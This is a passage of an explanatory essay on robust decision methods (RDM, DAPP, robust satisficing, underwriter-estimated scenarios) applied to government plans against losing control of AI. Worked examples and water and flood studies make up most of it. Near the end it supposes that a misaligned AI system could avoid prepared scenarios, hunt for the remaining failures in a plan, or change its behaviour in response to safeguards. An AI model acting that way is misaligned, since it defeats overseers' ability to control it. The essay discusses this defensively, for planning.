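Anyone willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses instead. Let *p* be the chance that the future is either fast or abrupt. Assume that those two are equally likely, and that the slow and expected futures are also equally likely. The trigger plan then loses 14 on average in the slow and expected futures and 114 in the fast and abrupt ones, so its expected loss is

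14 × (1 − *p*) + 114 × *p* = 14 + 100*p*

Early restriction always loses 40, so the trigger plan is better until *p* exceeds 26 percent.

| Expected loss | *p* = 10% | *p* = 26% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 57 | 65 | 77 |
| Timed safeguards | 25 | 41 | 65 |
| Early restriction | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Trigger plan | 24 | 40 | 64 |

As with the company's choice of permissions, the government needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 26 percent, not its exact value. But that threshold depends on how bad it would be to lose control. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 2.6 percent. Two officials who agreed about the odds could therefore still disagree about the plan, because one thought a permanent loss of control much worse than the other did.

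The trigger plan beats the timed safeguards by only one unit, a lead that depends on assuming even splits. It does 7 units better than the timed safeguards in the slow and abrupt futures and 5 units worse in the expected and fast ones. It is therefore better only if the slow and abrupt futures have a combined probability above 5 in 12, or about 42 percent. An official who was 70 percent sure of the expected scenario should prefer the timed safeguards to the trigger plan. But early restriction might be better than either plan, so the official would also have to check how likely the fast and abrupt futures were, which someone planning only for the expected scenario would not do.

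### When a trigger leaves enough time

Whether the trigger plan works in the fast future is a matter of timing. Suppose a signpost doubles every *d* months, and the government sets its trigger *k* doublings below the level at which control fails. The signpost then takes *k* × *d* months to get from the trigger to the point of failure. If the government takes *δ* months to notice that the signpost has reached the trigger, and its response has a lead time of *L* months, the response comes in time only if

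*kd* − *δ* ≥ *L*

The company with the AI agents used a special case of this condition, with *k* = 0.5, *d* = 12, *δ* = 0 and *L* = 6.

Suppose the government sets its trigger two doublings ahead, at a quarter of the level where control fails. It needs one month to notice that the trigger has been crossed and six months to respond. Then the doubling time *d*, in months, must satisfy 2*d* − 1 ≥ 6, so it must be at least 3.5 months.

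The published doubling times for the length of tasks that AI can complete lie on both sides of this limit. If the doubling time is about four months, the response would be ready a month early. If it is 89 days, or 2.9 months, the response would be more than a month late. This difference of about a month between the estimates raises the loss in the example from 20 to 120.

The government is even less sure of *k*, because nobody knows the level at which control would fail. If control fails at half the level the government assumed, the trigger is only one doubling ahead and the doubling time must be at least seven months. Slow detection also raises the minimum. If detection takes four months, about the longest delay that the incidents of 2026 suggest, the doubling time must be at least five months, and neither estimate of it is that long.

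The government could cut the lead time from six months to three, for example by passing the necessary law in advance or rehearsing the response. The plan then works if the doubling time is at least two months, so it works in the fast future, though with no time to spare. The loss in that future falls from 120 to 20, and the plan's expected loss falls to 14 + 50*p*. The plan now beats early restriction unless *p* exceeds 52 percent, twice the earlier threshold.

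A quicker response would probably cost more to maintain. If *p* is 20 percent, the fast future has a 10 percent chance, so avoiding a loss of 100 there has an expected value of 10. The government could therefore more than double its spending on standby capacity, and the expected benefit would still exceed the added cost.

The government could instead keep the six-month response and set the trigger 3.5 doublings ahead, at about 9 percent of the level where control fails. This also works in the fast future, but a trigger that low might go off in the slow future too, causing a false alarm that costs 12. With that false alarm included, the plan beats early restriction only while *p* is below about 45 percent. In this example, the government therefore gains more from responding faster than from lowering the trigger, as long as the faster response costs little extra. Neither change helps in the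 abrupt future.

### The case for robust satisficing

RDM's supporters sometimes leave the final choice to the decision-makers, but when they recommend a rule, it is usually robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe this as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. They think planners who claim to maximise expected value when the odds are very uncertain may be deceiving themselves.

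The philosopher John Broome gives the opposite advice for climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but recommends estimating them as well as one can and maximising expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, see the main argument for robustness as an objection to this advice. The argument is that a policy with the highest expected value on one's best estimate may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows.

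Suppose the government has five advisers, who put *p* at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 percent. Their odds give these expected losses, with the trigger plan's response taking six months:

| Adviser's estimate of *p* | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger plan | 19 | 29 | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| Early restriction | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the government takes the middle estimate as its best guess, it should choose the trigger plan, which leaves it one unit better off. The same choice leaves it 19 units worse off on the most pessimistic estimate and 21 units better off on the most optimistic, so the table doesn't show that the trigger plan is a mistake. But the one-unit difference on the middle estimate gives little indication of how much is at stake.

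Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing with a range of odds like this, and Mogensen and Thorstad think most of them give one or two advisers too much power. One rule permits any plan that is best on at least one adviser's odds, so it would permit early restriction even if 99 of 100 advisers were against it. A more cautious rule judges each plan by its worst expected loss, so only the odds of the adviser at 45 percent matter. Another rule combines each plan's best and worst expected losses and ignores the three advisers in between. A rule that required a plan to be best on every adviser's odds would leave the government with no plan to choose.

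Under robust satisficing, the government chooses the plan that the largest number of the five advisers find acceptable. If they accept an expected loss of up to 45, early restriction satisfies all five and the trigger plan satisfies three. If they accept no more than 39, early restriction satisfies none and the trigger plan still satisfies three.

### Whether counting brings the odds back in

Counting advisers requires the government to decide how much weight each one deserves, and a simple count weights them equally. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this reintroduces probabilities, drawing on an objection by the statistician Leonard Savage. If the government thinks that one of its advisers has the right odds, and that each is equally likely to be the one, its own estimate of *p* should be their average, 25 percent. It then has a single probability and can compare expected losses.

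A supporter of robustness can reply that no adviser has to be right. When the evidence is thin, the most reasonable opinion may be the whole range from 5 to 45 percent. The count then measures how widely supported a plan is, not the chance that any one adviser is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive people will find this reply. Writers on DMDU often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a correct value to discover.

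This reply doesn't work for someone who counts futures instead of advisers, because only one future will happen. Counting the futures in which a plan is acceptable gives the same ranking as treating all the futures as equally likely and scoring each outcome 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't.

As the company's example showed, such a count also depends on which futures the analysts include. With a regret limit of 10, the trigger plan and early restriction each pass in two of the four futures. If an analyst split the slow future into two versions with the same losses, the trigger plan would pass in three futures and early restriction in two.

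The objection is a good reason not to choose a plan by counting simulated futures. It applies much less to RDM's practice of asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another, which makes the probabilities explicit.

### How good is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing for people who look at options one after another. Someone looking for a flat, for example, might stop searching at the first one that is good enough. RDM involves some searching too, since participants can suggest new plans along the way. But once the plans are side by side in a table, the government gains nothing by passing over a better one.

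A simple satisficing rule can lead the government to choose a plan that is worse than another in every future. Suppose a badly managed version of the trigger plan wastes 5 units in every future. It loses 13 in the slow future and 25 in the expected one, so it meets a loss limit of 25 in as many futures as the original plan. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest making "good enough" only one of the conditions a plan has to meet. The government could then still reject the badly managed version for being worse than the original in every future.

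They find a stronger argument for satisficing in the study of elections. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If somebody adds another combined policy with a more generous subsidy, the majority may split into two groups of 30 percent, and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of one combined policy would probably vote for both. Planners can divide almost any policy into many similar versions, so a rule that counts how often each plan is best is open to vote-splitting. Counting how often each plan is acceptable avoids this problem.

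This protection holds only if the standard for an acceptable plan stays the same when someone adds or removes a plan. RDM analysts usually define the standard by regret, which depends on which other plans are available. In the example, light monitoring has a regret of 25 or less only in the slow future. Suppose a court strikes down early restriction. Light monitoring's regret then falls to zero in the fast and abrupt futures, because none of the remaining plans does better there. It is now acceptable in three of the four futures, including two in which people lose control of AI.

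Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit where catastrophe is possible. They point out that if runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it. This argument applies equally well to a permanent loss of control. Analysts who prefer to minimize regret say that doing so helps leaders avoid choices that will look foolish in retrospect, but this reason is weaker when the worst outcome might leave nobody able to look back.

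Someone still has to choose the loss limit. Early restriction passes in no future with a limit of 25 and in all four with a limit of 40. The government could avoid an arbitrary number by accepting any plan under which people keep control, but then it would have to accept a plan with a loss of 99. A sensible compromise is to consider only plans that keep the chance of losing control below some level, and then compare their losses. That again requires at least rough probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict, but suspect that some voting method without a limit might turn out to be better than approval voting.

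They also observe that the methods were too new to have a record of success, especially on decisions whose effects take decades to appear, so the case for robust satisficing had to rest on whether it seemed reasonable in principle. A later article, *General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics*, argues that several DMDU methods are better understood as rules of thumb that institutions can use for many kinds of decision. If so, a theoretically flawed rule could still be worth following, as long as institutions that follow it decide better than those that don't.

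### Redrawing the table

All of these rules start from a finished table, but Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that someone first has to decide which plans and futures to put in it. Decision theorists have concentrated on how to choose once the table exists, while DMDU researchers have worked mainly on how to construct it. Helgeson suggests that constructing the table accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

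One way to define the futures is to start from a plan and ask when it would fail. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners wanted a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They used a model to find which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that goal. This divided the possible climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough, so climate scientists had to estimate only the chance that the climate would be too dry.

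The lead-time condition can do the same for the trigger plan. With a trigger two doublings ahead, it separates futures in which the doubling time is at least 3.5 months from those in which it is shorter. Experts could then concentrate on that question and on the chance of an abrupt loss that no signpost would reveal. But this division counts a response that is a week late and one that is a year late as equally "too late". It is also of little use for judging the timed safeguards, which depend on a date.

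Real cases with more unknowns produce rougher divisions. Helgeson cites a study of water demand in southern California that had 16 uncertain inputs. Scenario discovery reduced them to two regions defined by only three of the inputs. The regions contained 75 percent of the cases in which the main strategy failed, but the strategy succeeded in nearly four out of ten of the cases inside them. Officials accepted this inaccuracy in exchange for a picture they could understand and discuss.

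Analysts who start from one plan also tend to favour it, since they divide up the futures according to what matters for that plan. They usually correct for this by repeating the exercise from other starting plans. Decision theorists generally expect to end with one correct table, whereas DMDU analysts may give officials several, each showing a different weakness.

Drawing up the table also includes inventing plans, which decision theory mostly neglects. Helgeson's example is Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where managers might plan to add a runway. An adaptive version would compensate residents for the noise and attract more airlines in case the largest one moved its hub to Paris. It would also raise landing fees for polluting aircraft if emissions grew by more than 10 percent. These additions make it a new option that the managers hadn't considered.

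Adding a new option can help the government more than finding a better decision rule. Suppose it adopts the trigger plan with the three-month response and also permanently bars AI systems from a few critical networks. Suppose too that the ban adds 10 to the losses in each future and prevents the abrupt loss. The combined plan then loses 18, 30, 30 and 18 in the four futures. This is better than early restriction in all four, so the government can reject early restriction without first settling the dispute about rules. The same is true as long as the ban adds less than 20. Whether such a ban would really prevent an abrupt loss depends on facts about AI, not on the choice of decision rule.

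### Asking underwriters for the odds

Comparing expected losses still requires a source of probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario, and then commission the next scenario.

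Terrorism insurance provides a partial precedent. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered, and they had to estimate only the losses. Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability, which is much harder to give for a loss of control that has no precedent.

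They use a simple model to show what planners miss without such an exercise. A scenario's expected annual loss is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average damage. If underwriters give a disaster a 0.5 percent chance each year and expect it to cost $200 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If planners would notice only a share *π* of this risk without the exercise, they underestimate the expected loss by (1 − *π*) × $1 billion, or $700 million a year if *π* is 30 percent.

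This calculation measures the planners' error against the underwriters' estimate, and the model assumes that planners without the exercise can't produce a better estimate. It therefore shows how much the exercise adds if the underwriters are roughly right, but provides no evidence that they would be.

The proposal's best feature is that it separates the underwriters from the people who write the stories. This makes the underwriters less prone to the anchoring that worries the AI Futures Project, and they can more easily call a story improbable. Carpenter and colleagues are particularly concerned about "red line" events, whose expected loss is high enough to make a regulator ban or delay AI. Sceptical underwriters could prevent a frightening but very unlikely story from leading to a ban or delay, but anxious ones could cause an unjustified ban, especially in the early rounds, when a single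 bad estimate has more influence on the total.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Like RDM, their proposal can't cover a disaster nobody imagines. Their model treats disasters as independent, but one successful attack can inspire others, and a damaged power grid can disrupt banks. A misaligned AI system might also avoid the scenarios people had prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret would help, but it would also make them harder for outsiders to check.

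The model also assumes that policymakers are risk-neutral, meaning they consider a certain loss of $1 billion exactly as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion. Many people would reject this assumption for a loss that might be permanent, and underwriters have no special authority on whether to accept it.

Even so, rough estimates could be enough for the government in the example. If the underwriters' values of *p* ran from 5 to 20 percent, the trigger plan would have a lower expected loss than early restriction at every value. An official who maximised expected value and one who wanted a plan that held up across all the estimates could both support it. If the values ran from 5 to 45 percent, like those of the five advisers, the two might still disagree. The government could end their disagreement by learning to respond in three months, because the trigger plan would then have the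 lower expected loss for values of *p* up to 52 percent.

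## What experiments and practice show about the methods

Examples with invented numbers illustrate how a decision rule works but don't test whether real planners decide better with DMDU than with a single forecast. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents the method as a way to reach better decisions, not better predictions, and lists a fuller evaluation of its effectiveness among the work still to be done.

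Researchers have tested which plans people choose when they see several possible futures, and how those plans perform in simulations. It is much harder to find out whether the plans work better in the real world.

### An experiment with a fishery

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing an imaginary fishery to meet several goals under great uncertainty. Participants used a computer dashboard to explore possible futures and put together a policy. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions, which presented the futures either as scenarios or as forecasts with probabilities.

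Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, explained the design in a talk covered by *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023). Participants could put together 79 policies. Of these, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and five of the 18 were also robust. Someone who chose at random from the 18 would therefore get a robust policy 28 percent of the time.

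The two groups explored the options in much the same way, and equal numbers in each found policies with high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Members of the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured one future and planned for it.

That last answer is awkward for people who recommend maximising expected value. In theory, a planner with probabilities weighs every future, but members of the forecast group, the only group that had probabilities, were more inclined to plan around a single scenario.

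However, the forecast group found policies with a high expected value just as often, so the groups did equally well if only expected value matters. The task also made robust policies easier to choose, because five of them had a high expected value too. Early restriction of AI is a harder choice because it has large drawbacks in every future. The experiment doesn't show whether people who see scenarios would accept such drawbacks, or whether they should.

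According to Columbia University's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers began with a more ambitious hypothesis, that scenarios would help people redesign the decision. They planned to measure mainly how likely participants were to find an adaptive strategy that wasn't among the options first offered. The main published finding is about which strategies people chose, and the two groups explored to a similar extent, which gives no sign that scenarios made people search more widely. Finding new options would have been the more valuable skill for AI planning, because a new option can settle a dispute that no decision rule can.

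This evidence comes from choices in a simulated task, and there is little else like it. Parker said that researchers have rarely studied how scenarios affect people's thinking. Few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and their work is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate scenario discovery. Those methods also measure how people respond to an analysis, not how their decisions turn out.

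### Fixed and adaptive plans in the same futures

RAND analysts working with the Inland Empire water agency ran fixed and adaptive plans through the same 200 simulated futures. The fixed plans were 25-year investment schedules, while the agency could revise the adaptive plans along the way.

The original plan could fail even without extremely dry conditions. A 10 percent drop in rainfall and a 3 percent drop in the amount of water reaching the aquifers could be enough if imported water supplies also declined more than expected.

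*Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (Lempert and Groves, 2010) reports that making a water agency's existing plan adaptive removed 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes. Under the adaptive plan, the agency would invest more in water efficiency and storm-water capture only if monitoring pointed to a shortage. Speeding up water recycling and groundwater storage as well raised the reduction to more than 80 percent.

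These are large improvements, but the simulated agency never skips a five-yearly check or ignores the result. A real agency might argue about the figures or run out of money. AI companies have revised their triggers before reaching them, so a simulation that assumes they keep to their triggers would overstate what an adaptive AI plan could achieve.

The plan with the fewest failures was a fixed one that made every proposed improvement at the start. In AI planning, the equivalent would be acting before any warning. The study shows that adapting was much better than keeping the original plan, but RAND lacked good enough cost figures to show that it was also better than making every improvement early.

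The evidence on how managers' views changed is weaker, because it comes mainly from the people at RAND who developed the method. RAND wrote in 2008 that the analysis had "proved very helpful" to the agency. Lempert and colleagues add that it helped the agency build consensus among its constituents and ratepayers, including some who were dubious about climate change. If so, people who disagreed about the forecast still agreed on a plan, which is an important result, though it doesn't show that the plan was good. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025) argues that DMDU can build such agreement more widely and repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public.

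### RDM and DAPP on the same river

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applies both methods to the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river based on part of the Rhine delta. The model covers 100 years and adds up flood damage, casualties and the cost of protection. The uncertainties include the climate, land use and the strength of the dikes. Planners can choose from 20 measures, such as higher dikes, side channels that give the river more room, houses on stilts and earlier evacuation.

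For RDM, the researchers first simulated 5,000 futures without any new measures. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, nearly always because severe climate change coincided with urban growth. The researchers then tested measures, looked for the conditions in which they failed, and improved them.

| Plans tested | What counted as failure | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | Damage above €50 billion | 91% | 90% |
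| Higher dikes; more room for the river | Damage above €10 billion | 64%, in two boxes | 61% and 48% |
| Three stronger versions of the dike plan | More than 300 casualties | 41% | 54% |

As the plans improved, their failures became harder to describe. The box in the last row misses more than half of the failures, and nearly half of the futures inside it are successes. Kwakkel and colleagues changed the definition of failure along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. They did this mainly because the stricter definition would have given the algorithm too many failures to sort at the start.

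The last box was still useful because it suggested that the response should depend on the climate. The researchers added a signpost, the number of days with low river flow, averaged over 30 years. In the revised plan, the government strengthens the dikes further only if this average points to severe climate change. This change reduced costs, damage and casualties.

For DAPP, the researchers had an algorithm search through 1,000 pathways, testing each in 200 futures. A pathway moved on to its next measure if a flood of a specified size had occurred in the previous five years. The search produced 11 good pathways and a map showing how long each measure would be enough. One way of raising the dikes would last 50 to 75 years, depending on the climate, while the smaller side channels would last only a few years.

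| | RDM | DAPP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Plans examined | 14 | 1,000 |
| What planners must specify first | At least one plan, and what counts as failure | All the measures, and the rules for switching between them |
| Result | One adaptive plan | 11 pathways |
| Main insight | Which conditions cause failure together | Which measures can follow which, and when |

RDM needed less computing than DAPP but depended more on the analysts, who chose which of the 20 measures to try and how to improve them. Other analysts might have ended up with a different plan. DAPP searched much more widely, but only among the measures and switching rules the analysts had given it.

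Raising the dikes to withstand a flow expected once in 1,000 years was the only solution that appeared in both analyses. Yet when Kwakkel and colleagues scored the final RDM plan in the same way as the pathways, neither the RDM plan nor any of the pathways was better on every measure. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer one method in general. They measured simulated performance, and they say they looked at the plans and how they were drafted, not at results after implementation.

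They recommend combining the methods. A tipping point is usually a single value, such as the number of changes a year at which the company with the AI agents has to give up broad access, but that value shifts with the error rate. Scenario discovery can find the combinations of workload and error rate at which the plan fails, and a pathway map can then show what the company should do before it reaches them.

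Kwakkel and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons. RDM gave similar results to info-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough. In a water supply comparison, RDM and conventional economic optimisation gave quite different results. The choice of method can therefore change the recommendation, but a disagreement between two methods doesn't show which is right.

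### Why real outcomes are hard to measure

The Inland Empire study covered the period to 2030, so the agency will soon be able to add up what it spent and how often it ran short of water. Those totals will still provide little evidence about RDM, because the agency will have seen only one possible future. If the rain holds up, the original plan would have done well too, and the extra precautions will look wasteful.

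Researchers would need many agencies to tell good planning from luck. Suppose ordinary plans fail 10 percent of the time and plans made with DMDU fail 5 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need more than 400 agencies using each approach to detect the difference reliably. It would need even more if many of them went through the same droughts.

Nobody could run such a study on a worldwide loss of control, which might happen only once. Researchers could instead study smaller failures, such as a company being unable to stop an AI agent within an hour. Hundreds of companies could take part in drills, some after preparing with several scenarios and the rest after preparing with one.

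### What gets in the way

Water agencies have adopted these methods without proof that they improve outcomes. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* includes case studies of the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which used RDM on the Colorado River, and of California's Department of Water Resources. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California has used DMDU to stress-test its long-term plans since 2010.

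Stress-testing seems to be easier to adopt than monitoring. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an RDM analysis of the district's 2015 plan that RAND completed in early 2020. Ten years after the district began using these methods, the analysts still called the approach to monitoring "nascent". Lempert and Groves likewise call adaptive strategies an obvious solution in principle, but often difficult to develop and carry out. An AI agency that also stress-tested its plan before setting up monitoring might know how the plan could fail but have nobody watching for the signs.

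Scenarios can also mislead the people who use them. Parker warned that people may wrongly assume that all the scenarios in a set are equally likely. Added detail can also make a scenario more believable when it should make it less so. For example, a hot future with large cities may seem more likely than a hot future in general, although it can't be. Parker also thinks scenarios may not be enough when officials have to choose and want to know the odds. RDM addresses this by introducing probabilities late in the process, but a simple scenario workshop may never reach that step.

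Another problem with workshops is that people often produce fewer ideas in a group than they would separately, because they can't think of their own while discussing someone else's. Parker described a remedy in which participants write down their ideas alone before discussing the combined list. Officials who wanted to know how an AI policy could fail could do this in an afternoon.

Governments can leave out the uncertainty in even a careful analysis when they present it to the public. Jody Wong, a RAND researcher who spoke alongside Parker, used the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons as an example. An investigation found that the public version had removed expressions of uncertainty in the intelligence or hadn't made them clear enough. Similarly, a minister might announce that an AI plan works without mentioning the analysts' conditions that permissions hold and detection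 takes less than a month.

### From rivers to AI

Water planners have time to correct their mistakes. A 25-year plan that is checked every five years can be corrected four times before it ends. A two-year AI plan would need a check about every five months to allow the same number of corrections. If each correction took six months, the government would still be carrying out one when the next check was due.

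Shorter intervals also make signposts less reliable. If yearly readings of river flow vary independently, averaging 30 of them cuts the random variation to less than a fifth of that in a single reading. Someone planning for AI loss of control who can wait for only two readings can cut it only to about 70%. That planner must either accept more false alarms or choose signposts that vary less by chance, such as the permissions a company has granted its AI systems.

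The DAPP analysis avoided this delay by using floods as triggers. The AI equivalent would be to tighten the rules after an incident of a certain size. That is reasonable when the incident is a wiped database, since the company can recover and do better next time, but not when it is a loss of control that might be permanent.

Models of rivers are also much better than models of AI loss of control. Kwakkel and colleagues derived theirs from validated models of a real river, and they varied the strength of the dikes by only 10 percent either way, a range they chose for illustration. Estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete differ by a factor of more than two, and nobody has a validated model of how people lose control of AI. Scenario discovery captured only 41 percent of the failures of a fairly good flood plan, so it is unlikely to neatly describe how a good AI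 plan would fail. It is more likely to help identify crude weaknesses, such as a company's agents making far more changes than its staff can review.

The most important difference from water planning is that AI plans may have opponents. The Inland Empire agency reduced its high-cost futures from about 120 to 25, and the weather does not change in response to its plan. An AI system that wanted to escape oversight might look for the failures that remain in a plan, as might a company trying to get round a rule. If an opponent could bring about any of those failures, reducing their number would achieve nothing. Real opponents control only some of the conditions, so a lower count still has some value, but it is less reassuring for AI than for water. The description of each failure is more valuable for AI because planners can use it to fix the weakness, although publishing it could help an opponent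 find the weakness first.

The fishery, Inland Empire and Waas studies all concern natural resources, where nothing tries to defeat the plan. Defence planning is closer to AI because it involves an opponent, and RAND's planners for the Army already worried that an enemy might fake a signpost. RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance also involved attackers. Its analysts varied a risk-modelling firm's estimates of the likelihood of attacks to work out what the programme would cost taxpayers, and Congress did renew it. Varying estimates would not be enough for an AI system that changes its behaviour in response to the safeguards. Somebody also has to play the opponent, as testers do when they try to make a model misbehave.

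The fishery result may apply to AI more easily than the water results, because it concerns how people think and doesn't depend on a model of nature. Officials who see several AI futures would probably pay more attention to the worst ones too. But they would have strong opinions and institutional interests, and nobody in the experiment risked losing a lead over a competitor by choosing the cautious policy.

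Researchers could compare these planning methods by giving one group of officials a single detailed AI scenario, another a forecast with probabilities, and a third a set of contrasting scenarios. Each group would write a plan, and the researchers would test every plan in the same simulated futures, with a separate team playing the AI system and a rival company. The experiment would measure performance only in simulation, but it would take months instead of decades. The most informative futures would be ones that no group had seen, because any plan can look robust in the scenarios it was written for.
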